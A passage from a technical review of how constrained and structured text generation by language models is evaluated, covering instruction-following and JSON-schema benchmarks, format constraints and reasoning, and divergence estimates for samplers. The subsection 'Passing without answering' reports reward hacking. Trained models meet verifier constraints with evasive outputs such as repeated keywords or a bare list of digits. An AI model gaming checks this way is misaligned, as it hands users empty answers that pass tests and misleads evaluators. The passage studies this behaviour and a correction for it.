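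A pass is also weak evidence of control if the model would have satisfied the constraint anyway. One IFEval prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 486 words that almost any answer would meet. The uncontrolled pass rate, Z, is therefore a useful baseline. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 versions of leading models as coding agents and scored them separately on rules that go against the models' usual behaviour. Every model scored lower on these rules than it did overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

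### JSONSchemaBench

A JSON schema specifies which fields a JSON document may contain and what values they may take. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) contains 9,558 schemas for testing engines, the software that enforces them. About 6,000 came from public code on GitHub, and the rest from sources such as function-calling data, Kubernetes (a system for managing servers) and the *Washington Post*. The paper groups the GitHub schemas by size, from fewer than ten fields to more than 500, and leaves the smallest and largest groups out of its experiments.

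They distinguish three kinds of coverage:

- **Declared coverage** is the share of schemas that the engine accepts without an error.
- **Empirical coverage** is the share for which the output in the experiment fits the schema.
- **True coverage** is the share for which the engine permits every valid document and no invalid one. Testing cannot establish this fully, because a schema usually allows infinitely many documents.

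The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, which is the pass rate on accepted schemas. The table shows the results for the 1,240 GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

| Engine | Accepted | Valid output | Compliance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
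| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's engine had a perfect compliance rate because it rejected 91% of the schemas. Guidance failed on nearly a third of the schemas it accepted, yet it produced valid output for more than four times as many schemas as OpenAI's engine. OpenAI's engine ran with OpenAI's own model and the others with a small Llama model, so the shares of valid outputs are not strictly comparable. But the low acceptance rate of OpenAI's engine comes from the engine itself, so a better model would not change it.

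A high compliance rate is still valuable because a program can try another method when an engine rejects a schema, while an invalid document may cause trouble later. Someone choosing an engine therefore needs both numbers, preferably measured on their own schemas.

Outlines did worse than using no engine, mainly because it exceeded the time limits. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to prepare each schema and 40 seconds to generate the output, but Outlines needed up to ten minutes for some common schema features. They tested software from around the start of 2025.

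Empirical coverage has a weakness too, because it rests on one output per schema. An engine that fails to enforce a rule still passes if the model happens to follow it. Geng and colleagues also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which supplies documents labelled valid or invalid for 45 groups of features. An engine passes a test only if it permits all the valid documents and blocks all the invalid ones. XGrammar raised errors in only three groups but let invalid documents through in 38, while Guidance raised errors in 25 and let invalid documents through in one. Engines can also be too strict and block valid documents, as llama.cpp did in 18 groups. A pass rate cannot detect this fault, because an overly strict engine may still produce only valid documents.

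Geng and colleagues measured speed only on schemas that all the compared engines could handle, because an engine that rejected the difficult schemas would otherwise have looked faster. On the function-calling schemas, the model took 15.4 milliseconds per token without an engine, about 30 with llama.cpp or Outlines, and 6.4 with Guidance. When the schema allows only one next token, Guidance saves time by inserting it without running the model. The benchmark comes from the Guidance project, whose engine did best overall, so an independent replication would be useful.

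A document can fit its schema but contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores the accuracy of each value as well as the format. Geng and colleagues tested accuracy separately, on reasoning tasks discussed below.

### From IFEval to IFBench

IFEval no longer distinguishes well between strong models. By June 2026, the best open model listed by LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, scored 95%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained models for IFEval's 25 types of instruction, and built IFBench to test 58 new ones, such as including exactly as many numbers as specified, writing every nth word in French, and writing two statements for every question. They added these instructions to 300 unpublished user requests and had people check that each combination made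 sense.

Scores were far lower on the new instructions. *STAIF* (2026) reports the following percentages of prompts on which a model followed every instruction.

| Model | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | IFBench, strict | IFBench, loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8 | 91.2 | 38.7 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4 | 90.5 | 39.7 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 39.7 | 50.3 |

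Pyatkin and colleagues take this gap as evidence that models had overfitted to IFEval, but it could also be due to the new instructions, which they chose to be difficult. Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained a model on limits such as "at most 30 sentences", with numbers from 20 to 40, and tested it on limits from 1 to 20. It consistently did worse than a model trained on that lower range, even though the type of instruction was the same.

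IFBench scores have since risen quickly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by another Grok model and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%, a gap of about one prompt in 300. *ComplexIF* (2026) reports a 95% margin of error of 5.6 percentage points for scores near 45%, and the same calculation gives about four points at 83%. Models can still improve on IFBench, but the gaps between the leaders are too small for it to rank them.

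ComplexIF, which places several constraints in longer conversations, is harder than IFBench and leaves more room for improvement. Seven open models scored only 46% to 67% as high on ComplexIF as on IFBench. The models ranked similarly on both benchmarks, so IFBench seems to measure an ability that carries over to other tests.

### Passing without answering

Pyatkin and colleagues released 29 more types of instruction for training, with programs to check them. They used these and IFEval's instructions to train an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each instruction it followed. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. But GPT-4.1 judged that the model's answers from before training addressed the original requests better. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices and also required certain keywords, and the trained model just repeated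 the keywords in bold.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found similar behaviour in leading models. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, which three AI judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges rated this answer 2.00, but IFBench counts it as a complete success. Models with higher IFBench scores tended to get lower ratings for their answers.

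By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an answer in the conditional distribution depends both on whether it meets the constraint and on p(x), here its probability given the request alone. IFBench measures only whether the answer meets the constraint. If the constraint is to include exactly five numbers, a bare list of five digits passes. But a model given only the request would very rarely produce such a list, so it should also be rare in the conditional distribution, provided that the model produces fuller answers with exactly five numbers reasonably often.

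Using the checker as a training reward makes the problem worse. In five experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, this raised the average IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. A stronger KL penalty preserved quality in the smallest model, but its IFBench score barely improved. Rewarding p(x) directly, as an average per token, led to long, repetitive answers because repetition is easy to predict.

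CALIF gives a bonus only if this average lies between two reference values, which come from the original model's answers with and without the constraint. Answers above the upper value get no reward at all. CALIF raised the average IFBench score to 34.6% and kept the quality rating at 4.59.

Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, since a summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet will probably be worse than an ordinary one. The ratings don't separate this loss from loss caused by evasion, but the list of digits is clearly evasion.

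Benchmarks can also set minimum standards for quality. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred models, uses a version of IFEval that gives zero to answers that are incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, even if they follow the instructions. This would catch an answer that just repeats keywords, but a short, evasive answer might still pass.

### A test with brackets

Scribner and colleagues, who developed PASTA-G, tested whether four open models could follow a simple nesting rule without a mask. They told the models to write a short, correctly nested sequence using two types of bracket. For example, "<[]>" is correct, but "<[>]" is not, because the angle bracket closes before the square bracket inside it.

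The models were Llama 3.3, Olmo 3.1, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 32 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. All four often failed, and all did worse when less common brackets such as "<>" and "{}" replaced round and square ones. The rule is the same for every bracket type, so the decline suggests that the models rely partly on familiar examples. Angle brackets and braces also have other uses in code, and a model's tokens may combine them with neighbouring symbols, which could also explain the decline. Either way, success with a familiar format is weak evidence that a model will manage an unfamiliar one without a mask.

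### Do format constraints harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reason less well when they must answer in a format such as JSON. It tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on arithmetic word problems (the GSM8K dataset), tracking objects that people swap, and joining the last letters of several names. Accuracy usually fell as the format became stricter. But on classification tasks, strict formats often did as well as free text or better, perhaps because they limited the model to the permitted answers.

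One cause was the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the model had to answer without first working through the problem.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured generation, and objected that the prompts were unequal. The free-text prompt described the expected form of the answer, but one JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt reran the tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. On the last-letter task, the same JSON prompt gave 73% accuracy without enforcement and 77% with it.

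Kurt concludes that structured generation improves performance, but the last-letter test had only 150 questions, so the difference is six answers. On the other two tasks, accuracy was one and three percentage points higher with enforcement. These results are good evidence that enforcement doesn't greatly reduce accuracy, but only weak evidence that it improves it. Geng and colleagues later used Kurt's prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and compared four engines with unconstrained output. Every engine matched or exceeded the unconstrained accuracy on every task, and Guidance exceeded it by 3.3 to 3.7 points.

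Tam and colleagues' own results for GPT-4o-mini also help to separate the prompt from the enforcement. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Free text | Format requested in the prompt | JSON mode | Schema enforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word problems | 94.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Swapped objects | 82.9 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Last letters | 83.1 | 84.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

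Requesting a format without enforcing it lowered accuracy on the word problems by about seven points. On all three tasks, accuracy was higher with an enforced schema than with a request alone, although the variation between prompts was larger than most of these differences. The loss therefore seems to come more from requesting the format than from enforcing it by masking.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) identifies a case in which the constraint itself must do harm. If the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in a single step, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited kind of computation in one step. For example, it cannot decide for every network whether a route connects two given points, unless two classes of problem that researchers believe are different turn out to be the same. A suitable transformer that can write intermediate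 steps first can solve this problem and any other that a computer can solve in a comparable number of steps.

This harm is separate from the distortion caused by masking. Even a perfect sampler would not remove it, because a constraint that requires a bare answer excludes all written reasoning. The solution is to change the constraint to permit reasoning before an answer in the required format.

CRANE lets the model write freely and applies the grammar only between markers that surround the formal answer. It was up to ten percentage points more accurate than both ordinary masking and unconstrained generation on two sets of reasoning problems. In one example, the masked model gave a well-formed but wrong formula for the cost of hiring a vehicle. The unconstrained model reasoned first but made a syntax error, and CRANE produced a correct formula. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) similarly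 let the model reason until it writes a trigger token, then enforce the format.

A comparison isolates the effect of enforcement if both conditions use the same model, prompt, examples, field order (with reasoning first) and method of extracting answers. Kurt's test with the same JSON prompt comes close. Comparing free text with JSON is also a fair way to decide which complete system works better, provided their prompts are equally well designed. Comparing a model that reasons with one that must answer at once measures the value of reasoning. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect enforcement to reduce accuracy if the format leaves room for reasoning.

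How answers are extracted from replies can change the measured accuracy considerably. Tam and colleagues used a second language model to find the answer in each reply. Kurt found that, for the same set of free-text replies from Llama 3 8B, this method gave an accuracy of 57%, compared with 35% for a strict pattern and 61% for a more flexible one.

### A perfect score from a single text

A sampler that always returns the same valid text has a pass rate of 100%. With the 17-string grammar from the section on masking, a program that always prints 00000 has a total variation distance of 16/17, or about 0.94, from the conditional distribution. Masking also has a pass rate of 100%, but its distance is 0.44. Checking more outputs would not reveal this difference, because every permitted text counts as a pass however often the sampler repeats it.

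## How can one tell whether the right distribution was sampled?

A program can check a constraint by reading a single output, but to check the distribution it has to compare how often a sampler writes each text with how often it should, which is p(x) Φ(x) / Z. Suppose a sampler writes a certain valid text with probability 0.002, and the base model gives that text probability 0.00001. If Z is 0.005, the sampler's probability for that text is correct. If Z is 0.05, the sampler writes the text ten times too often. Checking the sampler this way therefore requires an estimate of Z, as well as p(x) Φ(x), which can be computed for any given text.

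### From scores to a divergence

Let t be the target distribution and q the sampler's distribution. Substituting t(x) = p(x) Φ(x) / Z into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(q ‖ t) = average over q of log [q(x) / (p(x) Φ(x))] + log Z

KL(t ‖ q) = average over t of log [p(x) Φ(x) / q(x)] − log Z

A program can compute everything inside the averages if it has the sampler's probabilities, as masking software does. Adding or subtracting log Z turns the averages into divergences. As in training, KL(q ‖ t) is large mainly when the sampler produces some texts too often, and KL(t ‖ q) when it produces some too rarely.

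For a hard constraint, a user can estimate Z as the fraction of base-model samples that pass. If one sample in 435 passes, 100,000 samples contain about 230 passes, and the typical error in log Z is about 0.07. Counting fails when passes are too rare to find. A user can also estimate Z by averaging the sampler's importance weights, but this can hide the fault the user is looking for. Suppose a sampler reproduces half of the target perfectly and never produces the other half. Its probabilities for the half it produces are twice the correct ones, so every weight is exactly Z/2. The estimate of log Z is then too low by log 2, and the estimated KL(q ‖ t) is zero instead of 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn from q.

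### Bounding log Z from both sides

Zhao and colleagues solve this by bounding log Z from above as well as below. The lower bound comes from an ordinary run of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). Multiplying the average weights from each step gives an estimate of Z that is correct on average. The logarithm of this estimate is too low on average, because underestimates lower the logarithm more than equally large overestimates raise it.

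The upper bound requires one exact sample from the target. The program runs SMC again but forces one of the K particles to follow that sample, keeping at least one copy of it at every resampling step. The logarithm of the same product now overestimates log Z on average. Both bounds approach log Z as K grows.

In the example with 17 binary strings, masking gives 00000 a weight of 1/16 and every other string a weight of 1, and log Z is log(17/32) ≈ −0.633. The table uses importance sampling, which is SMC without resampling.

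| Texts per run | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.386 | −0.163 | 1.22 |
| 2 | −1.009 | −0.398 | 0.61 |
| 10 | −0.677 | −0.592 | 0.09 |

With one text per run, the lower bound is 0.75 nats below log Z and the upper bound is 0.47 nats above it. These gaps are the two KL divergences between the masked and conditional distributions.

With more texts, the probability of the text that the sampler returns is hard to compute, but the gap still provides a bound. It equals the sum of the KL divergences in both directions for the whole run, including the discarded texts. Ignoring part of an outcome can never increase a divergence, so the two divergences between the returned text's distribution and the target add up to at most the gap.

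A narrow gap guarantees that the sampler is good, but a good sampler can also have a wide gap. With ten texts per run, for example, the gap is 0.09 nats, even though the two divergences for the returned text add up to only about 0.003. The guarantee covers only one text per run, not a batch of ten texts from the same run, which may share their opening words.

In the bracket language from the section on masking, the lower bound can be far below the true log Z, which is about −18. Ten masked samples almost never include the empty string, so the lower bound is below −34. An exact sample is almost always the empty string, and the upper bound is about −10. The wide gap between the bounds shows that ten samples are far too few.

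### Where exact samples come from

Rejection sampling gives exact samples when valid texts are common enough. When they are rare, as in the test with toxic stories described earlier, someone evaluating a method may still be able to make enough draws for one test, even if a user could not do so for every output. For small languages, a program can list every valid text and sample from the list.

A third source works when the condition is something the model generates. To test writing that leads up to a given ending, Zhao and colleagues let the base model write 25 tokens and treated the last ten as the required ending. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the conditional distribution given that ending. This takes no more work than ordinary generation, but it only tests endings that the base model wrote. A sampler that does well on these may do worse on a user's chosen ending, which may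 be much less natural.

Zhao and colleagues used their estimates of log Z to compare three ways of training a sampler. Each cell below gives KL(q ‖ t) followed by KL(t ‖ q), in nats. PPO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm mentioned earlier.

| Task | Learned twists | Distributional policy gradients | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic stories | 1.11 / 1.07 | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.98 / 1.32 |
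| One-star reviews | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 1.04 / 0.87 |
| Text leading to a given ending | 23.9 / 8.9 | 13.3 / 4.9 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

On toxic stories, PPO is the best of the three methods by KL(q ‖ t), which it minimises in training, and the worst by KL(t ‖ q). On the last task, it does better than learned twists in one direction and worse in the other. The ranking can therefore depend on which direction a paper reports.

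### Do closer samplers give better answers?

Loula and colleagues compared methods without estimating log Z. They measured log Z − KL(q ‖ t), which is the average of log [p(x) Φ(x) / q(x)] over the sampler's outputs. Z is the same for every method on a given problem, so a method that scores 2 nats higher than another has a divergence 2 nats smaller. The scores do not show whether even the best method is close to the target, and they cannot be compared between problems.

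For methods that choose among several particles, they used the lower bound described above, which makes a method look somewhat worse than it is. Runs that produced no valid text would have made the divergence infinite, so they repeated each run until it succeeded and adjusted for the failure rate. They did not measure KL(t ‖ q), because exact samples were impractical to get. As a result, the test penalizes lost variety only lightly. A sampler that covers only a tenth of the target, in the right proportions, has a measured divergence of just log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats.

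They ran each method 100 times, with ten particles, on one problem of median accuracy from each of their four tasks. They concluded that task scores improved because the methods approximated the target better. The next table compares the divergence results with the task scores reported earlier, for methods that include the compute-intensive check. "No" means no significant change. The data science task has no row for weight correction because it used no mask.

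| Change to the method | Task | Closer to the target? | Better task score? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight correction | Goal inference | Yes | No |
| Weight correction | Molecules | Yes | No |
| Weight correction | Text-to-SQL | Yes | Yes |
| Resampling | Goal inference | Yes | Yes |
| Resampling | Data science | Yes | Yes |
| Resampling | Molecules | No | Yes |
| Resampling | Text-to-SQL | No | No |

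The two columns agree in four of seven cases. The largest gain in score, from resampling on molecules, came without a significant change in divergence. The disagreements may arise because the divergences come from a single problem per task and the scores from the whole benchmark. But with so few problems, the evidence that closeness causes better answers is weak.

Sampling closer to the target should help only if the target itself favours good answers. Loula and colleagues also measured the correlation between an answer's estimated probability under the target and its score. When the target included only the base model and the grammar, the correlation was 0.81 on text-to-SQL and 0.14 on goal inference. Weight correction improved accuracy on text-to-SQL but not on goal inference, where the base model was uninformative.

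Adding the compute-heavy check raised the correlation on goal inference to 0.68, but it also changed the target distribution. Resampling then raised the correlation to 0.79 without changing the target, so the second increase is better evidence that accurate sampling helps.

### Listing every valid text

Listing every valid text, as Nie and colleagues did for their small languages, gives Z exactly. Such tests need no bounds and can reveal a distortion in any part of the distribution.

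Counting samples is less precise than comparing probabilities. Even if a perfect sampler draws N texts from k possible ones, the observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities by a total variation distance of up to ½√(k/N) on average. With a billion equally likely texts and 10,000 samples, hardly any text would appear twice, and the measured distance would be close to its maximum of 1 even for a perfect sampler.

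The formula also casts doubt on one published result. In a sampling test on JSON records with a method and a path, Nie and colleagues measured a distance of 0.60 for a decoder that should be exact, and attributed it to sampling variance. There are 24 such records, so 10,000 samples should give a distance of at most about 0.02. Sampling variance would produce a distance of 0.60 only with fewer than 20 usable samples, so the test may have had some other fault. Running a sampler known to be exact helps check the measurement itself.

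This design's weakness is that small languages may not represent real ones. Nie and colleagues claim closeness to the target only for languages whose strings they can list, which excludes most JSON with free-text fields. The distance from the target also depends on the base model, and it was very different for a toy model and Qwen3-8B on the same bracket grammar.

### Comparing probabilities on a set of samples

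For larger languages, Özgü and colleagues compared the distributions only on the valid texts among 1,000 base-model samples (see the section on masking). Rescaling both distributions to sum to 1 over that set removes Z from the comparison, but it also leaves out any probability the sampler gives to other texts.

With the 17 binary strings, a set of ten valid samples lacks 00000 about 55% of the time. When 00000 is missing, the measured divergence after rescaling is exactly zero, although the true value is 0.47 nats, because masking and the conditional distribution both make the other 16 strings equally likely.

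Özgü and colleagues tested for this problem on four grammars by increasing the number of distinct valid texts in the set. Divergence stayed low for their own method but rose steadily for Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, which had looked competitive only because the set was small.

The same 1,000 draws would give a better estimate of KL(t ‖ q). The share that passes estimates Z, and the texts that pass are exact samples from the conditional distribution, so both can go into the formula without rescaling. In the binary example, ten samples without 00000 would give 0.63 nats instead of zero, provided that the estimate of Z is accurate. The estimate is still noisy, but it accounts for the probability that masking assigns to the missing string.

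### Averages, divergence from the base model and variety

Khalifa and colleagues report the average of each controlled feature, the divergence from the target, the divergence from the base model, and two measures of variety. Distinct-n counts repeated word sequences within a text, while Self-BLEU measures overlap between different texts. Because they have no exact samples, they estimate KL(t ‖ q) by reweighting texts from a proposal distribution. This estimate can miss any part of the target that the proposal rarely reaches.

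To see what each measure detects, suppose a base model writes a valid biography of an athlete 1% of the time. There are 100 valid biographies, all equally likely, and half are about women. One sampler draws exactly from the conditional distribution. Another always returns the same biography, and a third always picks between the same two, one of a woman and one of a man, with equal probability.

| Measure | Exact sampler | One fixed text | Two fixed texts |
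| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs that meet the constraint | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Biographies of women | 50% | 0% or 100% | 50% |
| Average log-probability under the base model | −9.21 | −9.21 | −9.21 |
| Different texts in 100 outputs | about 63 | 1 | 2 |
| Total variation distance from the target | 0 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| KL(sampler ‖ target), in nats | 0 | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| KL(target ‖ sampler) | 0 | infinite | infinite |
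| KL(sampler ‖ base model), in nats | 4.61 | 9.21 | 8.52 |

The pass rate and the average log-probability, a common measure of fluency, are the same for all three samplers. The share of women is wrong for the sampler with one fixed text but right for the one with two, so a sampler can match the required averages and still lose almost all variety. Distinct-n would not detect either fault if no biography repeats its own words.

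The divergence from the base model detects both, but only if one knows how large it should be. When a sampler has exactly the required averages, the identity from the section on proportions says that

KL(sampler ‖ base) = KL(sampler ‖ target) + KL(target ‖ base)

For a hard constraint, the last term is −log Z, here 4.61 nats. The rest of the reported divergence is the sampler's divergence from the target. Without an estimate of Z, a reader cannot tell whether a reported divergence of 8.52 nats is unavoidable because few texts satisfy the constraint, or suggests that the sampler has lost most of the valid texts.

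Variety also needs a reference value, because a more varied sample is not always closer to the target distribution. If some valid texts should be much more common than others, a sampler that returned all of them equally often would look more varied than an exact one. In the comparison described in the first section, Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the same measure of repetition to prompted texts and to samples from the true conditional distribution.
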